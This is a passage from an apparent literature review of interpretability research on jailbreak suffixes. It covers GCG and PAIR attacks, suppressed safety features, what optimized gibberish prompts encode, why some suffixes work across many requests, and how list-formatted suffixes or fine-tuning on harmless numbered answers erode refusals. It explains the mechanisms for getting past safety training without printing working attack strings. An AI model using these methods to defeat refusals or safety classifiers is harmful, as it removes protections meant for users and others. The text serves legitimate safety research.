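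Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tracked a measure of harmfulness across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. At each layer, they used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each group, then projected the activation at the prompt's last token onto that direction.

For harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the reading stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and reached about 0.4 or more near the end. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated. The other three models showed the same pattern. Jailbreaks tended to cross the researchers' detection threshold around layer 7, while prompts about social stereotypes crossed it around layer 19.

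A small classifier based on these trajectories reached F1 scores of 92.1 to 98.4 out of 100 on WildJailbreak. The paper claims that the classifier beat all four dedicated guard models whichever chat model it used, but in its reported results only the OLMo2 version beat the best guard model, which scored 96.9.

These high readings can be consistent with the evidence that jailbreak prompts look harmless at the last token, because a direction fitted to separate harmful from harmless prompts can pick up information that the refusal direction misses in the same activation. The two kinds of study also use different prompts. WildJailbreak's labels describe only the prompt, so a model may have refused many of the jailbreaks that the classifier caught. The paper also doesn't report separate results for GCG.

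The steady rise is also less informative than it looks, because each layer has its own direction. A higher reading in a later layer may mean only that the two kinds of prompt are easier to separate there. Mohammad and Bayazıt give a theoretical argument for the rise, but it assumes most of what they set out to explain, namely that the projection of harmful prompts increases from layer to layer.

### Features that the prompt drives but other features hold down

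A safety feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt would activate it, or because other features hold it below its threshold even though the prompt pushes it towards activity. Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that some jailbreaks work in the second way. This would be a single-feature version of the second account, in which the model responds to the harm but the response never becomes visible.

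They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but break an MLP's computation into features instead of breaking up a single activation. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $P$, they defined its drive $\alpha$ and its suppression $\gamma$ as

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar{a}_s(P)$$

Here $e_f$ is the pattern the feature responds to, and $\bar{r}$ is the residual stream averaged over the prompt. The sum runs over active features $s$ with a sufficiently negative connection $w_{s \to f}$ to $f$, each weighted by its average activity $\bar{a}_s$. A feature counts as suppressed if its drive is positive and its suppressors are active.

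Swain and Dutta tested 50 candidate safety features in each of five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They switched off one feature at a time on harmful prompts that the model had refused. For 78% to 100% of the candidates, depending on the model, this turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance. Switching off the most influential feature turned refusal into compliance in 82.5% of trials.

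They then examined these features during jailbreaks with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request in readable language. For the features that scored highest on drive, suppression and importance to refusal, suppression rose two- to fourfold and activity fell by up to 80%. When the researchers strengthened a feature's suppressors without changing the prompt, the feature became less active and the model complied more often with related harmful requests. Random features had no such effect.

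This is causal evidence that suppressing safety features can produce compliance, but it doesn't clearly show that the model still registers the request as harmful. Drive and suppression are not independent measurements, because the transcoder computes a feature's activity from the same dot product that defines its drive, and the residual stream in that product already reflects whatever the suppressors have subtracted.

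The results also concern PAIR, which can reword the request, so they can only suggest what a GCG suffix might do. Measuring drive and suppression at the suffix and template tokens would show whether GCG has a similar effect.

### Why decoding harm isn't the same as using it

Several of these studies rely on probes, here meaning any method that reads a property from a model's activations. A low reading doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When Zhao and colleagues tested their harmfulness score on moderation examples from OpenAI, the version based on Qwen2 detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After they added a few examples from the relevant category to the harmful average, it detected 83% to 95%. The model hadn't changed, so the low detection rates had come from the probe.

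A high probe reading is just as easy to misinterpret. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, much of which may not affect a particular decision, and a probe can pick up anything that correlates with the labels in its training data. It might detect dangerous words, unusual formatting or the style of a jailbreak rather than anything the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

Because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, a probe at the last token of a request gives the same reading whether the request stands alone, precedes a failed suffix or precedes a successful one. The model refuses in the first two cases and complies in the third, so the reading can't explain the difference in behavior, however accurately it identifies harmful requests.

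To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. Zhao and colleagues did this for plain instructions, and found that moving activations along the harmfulness direction changed both refusals and answers about harm. Their experiments don't show whether the same link still works when a suffix is present. Researchers could test this by strengthening the harmfulness direction at the end of the suffix during a successful attack. If the model refused again, the link would still work, but the signal reaching it would have been too weak. If the model kept complying, even though an equal increase made it refuse harmless requests, the suffix would probably have blocked the link.

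Fine-tuning shows that a model can register a request as harmful and still comply with it. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then began to answer harmful requests that were not in the training set, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed.

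## What the tokens of an optimized string encode

A suffix leaves the model's vectors for the request unchanged, but it is less clear whether the suffix's own tokens mean anything to the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues call optimized suffixes unintelligible and opaque, which is fair for a human reader. But a model might still respond to such a string as a garbled instruction, or respond to a few meaningful words in it. Or the string might push the model's activations in a direction that helps the attack without meaning anything.

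Much of the evidence comes from optimized strings other than jailbreaks. Researchers have used GCG to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence or behave as though it had received some ordinary prompt. These prompts look much like jailbreak suffixes and come from the same kind of search, but they are easier to study because the researcher knows what each one should convey.

### Why the search returns gibberish

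GCG scores a string only by how probable it makes the chosen reply. Grammar and sense earn nothing, so a readable result would have to come about by luck. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, gives a rough idea of the odds. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

In *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), ordinary prompts had a perplexity of about 60 on Llama-2 7B, if the paper's figures are logarithms, as they appear to be. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, strings of 20 tokens. With 60 plausible choices per token, a crude estimate is that only about $10^{36}$ of these strings,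 or one in $10^{54}$, would look like ordinary text.

GCG would also have difficulty finding a readable string and could easily lose one it found. It replaces one token at a time, and changing one word of a sentence often makes the sentence incoherent unless a neighbouring word changes too. The search does not penalize incoherent text.

The search also favours unusual tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) checked how common each token was in the training text of two of the models it studied, for which that text was available. Optimized prompts relied on rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. The paper suggests that a model has learned less about rare tokens, which may give them a stronger signal during the search. This conjecture would help explain the fragments of code, foreign words and stray symbols in optimized strings.

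### Patterns in the noise

Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model reproduce a given sentence exactly. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna and took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a set of harmful texts. The search succeeded for 13% to 81% of the sentences, depending on the model and the source.

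Llama-2 7B assigned these prompts about the same low probability as random strings of tokens, but they weren't random. On average, about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the targets. The model has presumably learned to associate those words with encyclopedic prose, which would explain why the search selected them.

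Cherepanova and Zou also estimated how predictable each token is from the one before it, using entropy, which is lower when tokens are more predictable. The entropy was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimized prompts and 12.06 for ordinary prompts, which puts the optimized prompts about a fifth of the way from random to ordinary text. Even this may overstate their structure, because the search started from a row of exclamation marks, and any that survived would make the strings more repetitive without making them more meaningful.

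Shared words don't explain success very well either. Prompts that contained more tokens from the target sentence were not significantly more likely to work.

In all four models, the harmful sentences were the easiest to elicit. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may do little when the input resembles nothing the model saw during that training. But the harmful sentences were also among the more predictable texts for the models, and more predictable sources generally gave higher success rates.

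### Removing, replacing and reordering tokens

Small changes usually break an optimized prompt, which suggests that most of it is not noise. Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting or replacing a single token made more than 70% of working prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Moving tokens did slightly less damage, but over 95% of the prompts failed once at least four tokens were out of place. A prompt counted as working only if the reply contained the target sentence word for word. A jailbreak can succeed with many different replies, so it may tolerate more damage.

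In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested whether every token in a prompt is needed to produce its continuation. They worked mainly with Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, and 208 ten-token prompts that each produced a particular continuation. They removed tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts and removed about a fifth of all the tokens.

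The two results are consistent. If a fifth of the tokens are expendable, deleting one at random should break the prompt about four times in five, which is close to what Cherepanova and Zou found in other models. The search probably produces spare tokens because it fixes the length in advance and has to fill every position. Prompts optimized for chat-trained models may contain fewer of them. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten only 27% of the prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one chat-trained model in their study.

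Jailbreak suffixes also seem to contain few dispensable tokens. Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, found that on average only 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (about one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (about two) could be removed. They removed tokens during the search, which could still adjust the remaining ones, so a finished suffix might tolerate fewer removals.

Replacing a token reveals more than deleting it, because a substitute that works shows what the original contributed. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens at every position in the shortened prompts. About three quarters of the prompt tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was about 300, but the median was only 15, so some tokens were far easier to replace than others.

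Tokens with few substitutes behaved like keywords. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Tokens with hundreds of unrelated substitutes behaved like fillers, though they still couldn't be deleted. A filler may matter mainly because it occupies a position and keeps the other tokens the right distance apart.

Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Among all the cases where a replacement changed exactly one word of the continuation, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. This weak tendency suggests that the model builds its response at least partly from the meanings of separate tokens.

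The effect of an optimized prompt depends on the order of its tokens as well as on which tokens it contains. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared word sequences. The average was 0.03, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.06. Some of the order resembles ordinary language over short stretches. When two neighbouring tokens also occurred together in the training text, in either order, the prompt used the more common order 60.5% of the time.

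Ordinary text was similarly fragile, so the fragility of optimized strings doesn't prove that they work in some alien way. Ordinary prompts also contained keywords and fillers, and the researchers could remove 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation. What was left often read like a telegram, and shuffling it gave a BLEU score of 0.02. The main difference is that ordinary text has more tokens that can be removed, though the original prompts were also about four times as long as the optimized strings.

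### The last token and punctuation

Tokens near the end of an optimized prompt had the most influence on the model's continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues could almost never delete or replace the last token without changing the continuation. That token often formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, as an opening quotation mark does with the start of a quotation.

Melamed and colleagues found a similar concentration in 2025. They measured a token's influence by how much the model's output changed when they removed it. In one optimized prompt, the final full stop scored 16.23, while the next most influential token scored 2.75. Across their models, the most influential token was punctuation more often than any other kind. Cherepanova and Zou had already reported that removing the punctuation from prompts for Llama-2 made 97% of them fail.

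Position probably explains more of the effect than punctuation does. Both results that seem to favor punctuation have simpler explanations. Punctuation often comes at the end of a prompt, where almost any token has a large influence. Stripping it all out usually removes several tokens at once, and removing any two already disables over 90% of the prompts. Two other findings also count against punctuation. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete but only 24.1% of those they had to keep. Mu and colleagues rated punctuation as less important than words with a clear meaning.

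In a jailbreak prompt, the chat template's tokens come between the suffix and the reply, so the last suffix token doesn't come directly before the first word of the reply the way the last token of a free-standing prompt does. A well-chosen ending may still help, because the template tokens attend to the suffix, but experiments on free-standing prompts give little evidence of how much.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

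An unreadable string can reproduce more than a single sentence. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that would make a model behave as it does with a given ordinary prompt. They compared an ordinary prompt $p^\star$ with a candidate $p$ by sampling documents $d$ that the model writes in response to $p^\star$ and measuring how much less probable those documents are after $p$:

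$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^\star)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^\star) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied to whole documents instead of single tokens. The researchers call a string with a small distance an "evil twin". It is a "twin" because it does the same job and "evil" because people can't understand it.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the twin had a distance of 4.4. GPT-4's reconstruction of the prompt from the same sample of documents, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a distance of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical document was about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's version. These factors are large because small differences in probability at each word multiply over a whole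 document.

The twins did better than GPT-4's guesses on 92 of 100 prompts when the search started from those guesses, and on 54 when it started from arbitrary tokens. The search could fit the twin to one model's probabilities for particular documents, including details of wording that have little to do with the prompt's meaning, while GPT-4 only had to propose a plausible prompt. The twins' better results therefore don't mean that gibberish expresses the original prompt more faithfully than a paraphrase does.

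Many twins also contain recognizable pieces of the original. The twin for a question about aerating soil contains both "aerate" and "soil", and other twins include other topic words. When the search started from GPT-4's readable guess, some of these words may be left over from that guess.

Melamed and colleagues expected the rest of a twin to be padding. To test this, they replaced tokens with a special "unknown" token and measured the change in the model's output. Replacements generally changed the output more for twins than for the original prompts, so even tokens that looked like junk affected it. Rakotonirina and colleagues, by contrast, found many harmless substitutions. The "unknown" token is itself an unusual input, though, and may disturb the model more than a common word would.

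How much token order matters seems to depend on the model as well as the string. In the Pythia models, shuffling disturbed nearly every original prompt more than its optimized twin. In Mistral-7B, this was true of only a quarter of the pairs, and in Vicuna there was no clear difference.

### Scrambled text that models can use

Matching a model's output is indirect evidence that a string carries meaning. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* by asking questions about unreadable text. To make this text, they shuffled the words of an ordinary passage and inserted exclamation marks. They then used a GCG-like search to change the tokens so that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could best reconstruct the original passage from them.

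Next, they gave models the optimized passage with a question in plain English. Some passages described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple arithmetic problems. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged separately over the two models used in the search and five others.

| Task | Models | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
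| Invented facts | Used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | Not used in the search | 88% | 27% | 54% |

Shuffled passages contain all the original words, so they should have worked nearly as well as the optimized ones if keywords alone were enough. They worked less well, so the search must have added something, perhaps part of the original word order or tokens that signal how the words belong together. The lower scores in arithmetic suggest that the optimized strings preserved what a passage mentions better than how its quantities relate, although the arithmetic passages were also longer and their questions required several steps.

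To see how the models did this, Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's final layer. Words from the original passage tended to matter more than the tokens around them. The model's internal state also came closest to its state for the original passage after the model had processed the relevant part of the question. The string's effect therefore depended on its context, and the researchers note that the same string might not work like the original at all with an unrelated question.

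They also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions in unreadable form, each paired with an answer in plain English. On a mixed benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after this training, 0.760 after training on readable instructions, and 0.631 after training with the instructions left blank. For two smaller models, the scores with blank instructions came within about 0.03 of those with unreadable ones, so those models may have learned mostly from the answers.

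The title's claim about a language is too strong in one respect. The optimized strings keep words from the original passage, and the results became much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. The models can use the strings mostly as damaged English. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the models share a vocabulary in which strange tokens stand for ordinary ideas.

### What carries over to jailbreak suffixes

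Findings that follow from the search itself should carry over best to jailbreak suffixes. A jailbreak suffix also has a fixed number of positions to fill, its tokens affect one another, and its search ignores readability. It therefore probably contains both important tokens and filler, and stops working after small changes.

The findings about keywords are less certain to apply to jailbreak suffixes. An evil twin needs words that convey the topic, but a jailbreak suffix follows a request that already does so. The suffix is meant to make the model comply, and a word such as "soil" would not help with that. Any keywords in a suffix would more likely concern the reply, for example its format.

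The optimized prompts also had no refusal to overcome in most of these experiments. Successful jailbreak suffixes tend to lower the refusal signal, which an evil twin of a question about stars doesn't need to do. The same search may find meaningful words when the task requires a topic and rely on something else when the task is to prevent a refusal.

### From gibberish to fluent strings

Unreadable suffixes and hand-written jailbreaks are at opposite ends of a range of readability. A search can move towards the readable end if it also penalizes strings to which a language model assigns low probability. This penalty, called a fluency constraint, lowers perplexity by design. It also leaves far fewer strings to choose from, so the results will probably be somewhat less effective.

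Melamed and colleagues found such a loss in 2023 when they added a fluency penalty to their search for twins. The resulting twins contained fewer strange tokens, but the unconstrained search produced the closer twin for 70% of the prompts. In a separate test, they removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, keeping only those that appeared in a collection of English text. This did not significantly change how well the twins worked, so the search does not need rare symbols or foreign fragments. The loss seems to come from having to arrange tokens in a readable order.

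A fluency constraint should also change the content of a jailbreak string. A string made of real phrases has to rely on what phrases can express, such as a fictional setting, a role for the model to play, or an instruction about style or format. A reader could recognize these, whereas an unconstrained string can have an effect without expressing any of them.

Fluent optimized strings may also work differently inside the model, depending less on drawing attention away from the request and more on how the model interprets it. The hand-written jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested caused much weaker hijacking than GCG suffixes did, yet the readable suffixes in Yeo and colleagues' experiments still weakened the refusal features. The idea is an extrapolation from hand-written text, and a good test would measure dominance scores for optimized strings that are equally successful but differ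 in fluency.

A person can understand a readable jailbreak string and still be wrong about why it works, because its effect may not come from its meaning. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied short suffixes made of ordinary words on a typed decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The suffixes depended on particular words in a particular order and did not act as instructions. If they had worked by telling the model what to answer, other wordings of the same message should have worked reasonably well too.

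### Hidden instructions, compressed meaning or neither

On one view, an optimized suffix is a disguised instruction, and the model responds to it much as it would to "agree to help and begin right away". GCG optimizes for a compliant opening, so it could plausibly find such an instruction. Rakotonirina and colleagues mention that Geiping and colleagues had noticed fragments of instructions in several languages in some attack strings.

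However, optimized strings sometimes work better than the same instruction in plain words, which a coded instruction shouldn't do. Cherepanova and Zou compared their successful prompts with a plain request to repeat the target sentence. For Wikipedia sentences, Llama-2 7B gave each target token an average probability of about 55% after the gibberish and 15% after the plain request. The plain request worked better on Vicuna-7B, with about 91% compared to 77% for the gibberish. Llama-2's 15% may partly reflect a tendency to start with a polite phrase before repeating anything. Even so, the Llama-2 result and the weak hijacking by hand-written demands for agreement mean that most GCG suffixes probably aren't disguised instructions.

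Alternatively, the string may compress meaning into keywords and drop the grammar. This is the best explanation for many evil twins and for the passages of Duan and colleagues. It accounts for the topic words, the substitutes with related meanings, and the loss of performance when the search can't use the original words. It also fits the finding that ordinary prompts keep working after losing most of their tokens. The evidence is weaker for jailbreak suffixes because the request already states the topic, so the suffix doesn't need to.

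The remaining possibility is that a string produces a useful pattern of activations that no ordinary sentence would produce. Melamed and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. A simple classifier could tell optimized prompts from ordinary ones using only a few of the model's activations, even though both led to similar outputs. They also converted each layer's state at the last token into a prediction for the next word. In the chat-trained models, an optimized prompt and its readable counterpart gave similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers, and sharply converging ones in the last few, so the model seems to reach much the same output through different intermediate steps.

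Optimized prompts can take a different path through the model and still carry meaning. The activations that distinguish them also may not be the ones that make them work. The researchers tested this by setting the most distinctive activations to zero. They expected this to impair optimized prompts more, but in most layers it impaired both kinds about equally. Work on safety classifiers also suggests that optimized strings aren't completely meaningless. Researchers could interpret the neurons that GCG strings exploited and write readable texts that exploited them too.

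For free-standing prompts, the best-supported explanation is that the tokens encode compressed meaning. For jailbreak suffixes, it is more plausible that a few tokens carry recognizable content while many others matter for how they affect attention and the refusal signal. Repeating the substitution experiment of Rakotonirina and colleagues on successful GCG suffixes could help settle this. If words with related meanings preserved the attack, meaning would matter. If the only good substitutes were unrelated tokens with similar effects on attention and the refusal direction, a translation of the suffix would capture little.

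## Why some strings work on many requests

A GCG search on a single request optimizes the string only for that request, but many of the resulting strings also work on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their suffixes on the same 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes optimized for one instruction worked on more than 2% of the others, or about 15. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Strings at the top of that range are rare. Arditi and colleagues optimized 100 suffixes for Qwen 1.8B Chat, each for a different request, and found one that worked well on many different harmful prompts. Their findings about attention and the refusal signal come from that string, so a typical suffix may have weaker effects.

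Whether a suffix works also depends on the request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which calls universality "intra-model transfer", maps which suffixes worked on which requests in four models. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked widely. Successes were most common in Qwen-2.5-3B and much rarer in Llama-3.2-1B. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on others. This may be because GCG only makes a compliant opening more likely, and the increase can be enough for an easy request but too small for the harder one used in optimization.

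Some explanations of a suffix's universality emphasize how much of the attention output it supplies. Others emphasize the style of reply it produces or how far it moves the model away from refusal.

### Stronger hijackers work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each suffix's universality with how strongly it hijacks attention, as measured by the dominance score. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B-it, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings of the same items match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the two measures follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.55 means that, of two randomly chosen suffixes, the one that hijacks attention more strongly is also the more universal about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

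Suffixes that work on many requests tend to hijack more strongly even on the requests where they fail. If successful attacks had high dominance scores for some unrelated reason, universal suffixes would have higher average scores simply because they succeed more often, but that wouldn't explain the trend among failed attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that favouring hijacking during the search produced more universal suffixes, which is evidence that hijacking helps to cause universality.

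Still, a correlation of 0.55 is moderate. A suffix's rank by hijacking strength accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in its rank by universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30), and part of the rest is probably noise. A suffix that works on 2% of the instructions and one that works on 3% differ by only seven or eight successes, so the order of the weaker suffixes depends partly on chance.

The dominance score leaves out the direction of the suffix's contribution, which probably explains some of the remaining variation in universality. Consistency could matter as well. The suffix tokens attend to the request, so what they pass on to the template tokens changes from one request to the next. Two suffixes might have the same average dominance, but one might push against refusal on every request and the other only on certain topics, which would make the first far more universal. Measuring how much a suffix's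 contribution varies between requests would show whether consistency explains some of the remaining variation.

### Suffixes made from harmless answers

Another proposed explanation is that a suffix can carry a feature strong enough to dominate the model's behaviour, including its tendency to refuse. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Unleashing the Unseen*, first titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too*. (This is a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) By "feature" they mean a property that the suffix reliably gives to replies, such as a list format, not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder.

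To test the idea, researchers tried to make adversarial suffixes from only harmless material. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 harmless prompts in two formats, numbered points and verse, and used GPT-4 to filter out anything harmful or of poor quality. For each format, they then searched for a single suffix that made the formatted answers probable across all the prompts. Because the prompts covered many topics, a suffix that worked for all of them had to capture something the answers shared, which was mainly their format.

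The researchers made two versions of each suffix, one from real tokens and one from free embedding vectors, which replace the learned vectors that a model normally looks up for its input tokens. A free vector can take any values, whether or not they match a token, so nobody could type such a suffix into a chat window. Free vectors also give the search much more freedom, because each position has thousands of adjustable numbers instead of a choice among 32,000 tokens.

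They tested each suffix on 500 harmless prompts, to see whether the reply followed the format, and on 520 harmful requests. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with the format checked by hand:

| Suffix | Harmless prompts answered in the format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered points, free vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Verse, free vectors | 94.2% | 3.8% |
| Numbered points, real tokens | 86.8% | 67.8% |
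| Verse, real tokens | 87.2% | 0.0% |

The 99.4% result is for free vectors, so it doesn't apply to ordinary suffixes. The 67.8% result for real tokens is the fairer comparison, and it is still high for a string made without harmful examples.

The verse suffixes controlled the format about as well as the numbered ones but hardly affected refusal. A suffix can therefore control the style of a reply without making the model comply. The outcome also depends on the model's safety training. Mistral-7B, which Zhao and colleagues describe as weakly aligned, answered 66.8% of harmful requests when given the token version of the verse suffix and 89.0% when given the vector version. Llama-3-8B behaved more like Llama-2, answering 93.6% with the numbered vectors and 5.4% with the verse vectors.

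### Comparing the influence of suffix and request

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference between the two formats by how strongly each suffix influences the model. They measure this with the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes the first word of the reply. They record it for the request alone ($h_q$), the suffix alone ($h_s$) and the two together ($h_{qs}$), and then calculate the Pearson correlation between pairs of these vectors:

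$$\rho(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})(v_i-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar{v})^2}}$$

The sums run over the vectors' entries, and $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ are the averages of those entries. If $\rho(h_s, h_{qs})$ is larger than $\rho(h_q, h_{qs})$, the combined prompt produces a state more similar to that of the suffix alone than to that of the request alone, so the suffix counts as the stronger influence.

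With a meaningless suffix of 20 exclamation marks, the combined state had almost no correlation with the state for the suffix alone. With GCG suffixes, each optimized for one request, that correlation was high. For the free-vector suffixes in Llama-2, the combined state had a correlation of 0.95 with the state for the request alone when the suffix called for verse. When the suffix called for numbered points, the combined state had a correlation of 0.78 with the state for the suffix alone. The numbered-points suffix therefore seems to influence the combined state more than the request does, and the verse suffix less.

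However, the last hidden state is so close to the reply that it partly reflects the outcome. When the verse suffix fails, the model is about to start a refusal, as it would for the request alone, so the two states would be similar whatever caused the failure. The correlation is therefore better evidence of which reply the model is about to begin than of why it does so. Comparing only failed attacks, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, would be more informative.

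How the replies begin may explain the difference between the formats more simply. The sample answers in numbered points begin with "1.", which refusals rarely do, while a poem can begin with almost anything, including a refusal in verse. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a format that fixes the first token could avoid a refusal without being an especially strong influence in general. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but it fits their results. An easy test would be to train a verse suffix on poems that all begin with the same non-refusing phrase.

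### Styles hidden in jailbreak suffixes

A harmless style can work as a jailbreak, but ordinary jailbreak suffixes may not contain such styles. To check, Zhao and colleagues applied the same extraction method to 1,000 harmful requests and answers, then added the resulting suffixes to harmless prompts. Some of these suffixes gave the model's answers an obvious style. One led it to write answers as programs in BASIC, an old programming language, and another led it to repeat phrases over and over.

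In Llama-2, a suffix made of real tokens produced bullet points on 78.4% of harmless prompts and got the model to answer 77.8% of harmful requests. It was about as universal as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes in the same study, which worked on 76.7%. The researchers suspect the bullet points come from the training examples, since answers to harmful requests often consist of step-by-step instructions.

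The evidence is selective, however. Zhao and colleagues found these styles by reading replies, and they acknowledge that not every suffix produced one. They looked for styles only in suffixes from their own method, not in the GCG suffixes they used for comparison. One of their free-vector suffixes got Llama-2 to answer 93.5% of harmful requests but produced its supposed storytelling style on only 23.8% of harmless prompts, so storytelling was mostly not what made that suffix universal.

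### Fine-tuning on the same styles

If a dominant style can overcome refusal, a style learned in training should have much the same effect as one introduced by a suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sets of 1,000 harmless examples and then gave them harmful requests without any suffix. None of the models had answered these requests before fine-tuning. The table shows the share of the requests that two of the models answered afterwards.

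| Harmless training examples | Llama-2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 20.2% | 0.5% |
| Verse | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Numbered points | 80.4% | 72.7% |

The format that made the more effective suffix for Llama-2 also weakened safety far more when used as training data, even in GPT-4o, a closed model that the researchers had not used to make the suffixes. This suggests the weakness has something to do with the format itself and isn't just a reaction to strange tokens. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by He, Xia and Henderson, in which the harmless examples that most weakened a model's safety were often lists, bullet points or maths questions.

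But the experiment counts against the broader hypothesis that training on any sufficiently strong style would weaken refusals equally well. Training on verse weakened Llama-2's refusals slightly less than training on ordinary answers did, though verse is more distinctive than numbered points. Something about numbered points seems to matter. The opening of the reply is again a good candidate, because fine-tuning on numbered answers teaches a model to begin with "1.", and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens most.

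### The comparison with images

The idea that adversarial inputs contain features comes from research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that a classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the right label, including "non-robust features", which people don't notice and small changes to the image can reverse. An adversarial image fools the classifier by changing these features, while looking almost the same to a person.

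The comparison with suffixes has limits. Zhao and colleagues found features that people easily recognize, such as lists and repetition. They note that suffixes may also contain non-robust features that produce no recognizable style, but their experiments can't detect these. In the image account, features affect the model's output because they predict the label in the training data. The equivalent claim for lists would be that numbered points usually accompany helpful answers in a chat model's training data and rarely accompany refusals, so the model has learned to associate the format with complying. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

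The safety classifiers in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* are closer to the image work, because the paper describes their exploited neurons as responding to non-robust features. If a classifier uses a superficial cue to recognize safe text, a string containing that cue should work with many different texts, because the cue doesn't depend on their topic.

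### How far a suffix moves the model from refusal

Ball and colleagues look for the explanation in the geometry of the model's activations. They compare the residual stream at the end of the instruction with and without a suffix, in the layer where the refusal direction is most effective. Write $x_q$ for this vector with request $q$ alone, $x_{qs}$ for the vector with suffix $s$ added, and $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They define three quantities:

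$$C = \hat{r}^{\top}x_q, \qquad P = \hat{r}^{\top}x_q - \hat{r}^{\top}x_{qs}, \qquad O = \big\lVert (x_{qs}-x_q) + P\,\hat{r} \big\rVert$$

$C$ is the refusal connectivity, how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix. $P$ is the suffix push, and $O$ is the orthogonal shift, the size of the rest of the movement. In two dimensions, suppose the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and a suffix moves the activation from $(8, 2)$ to $(3, 5)$. The connectivity is then 8, the push is 5 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

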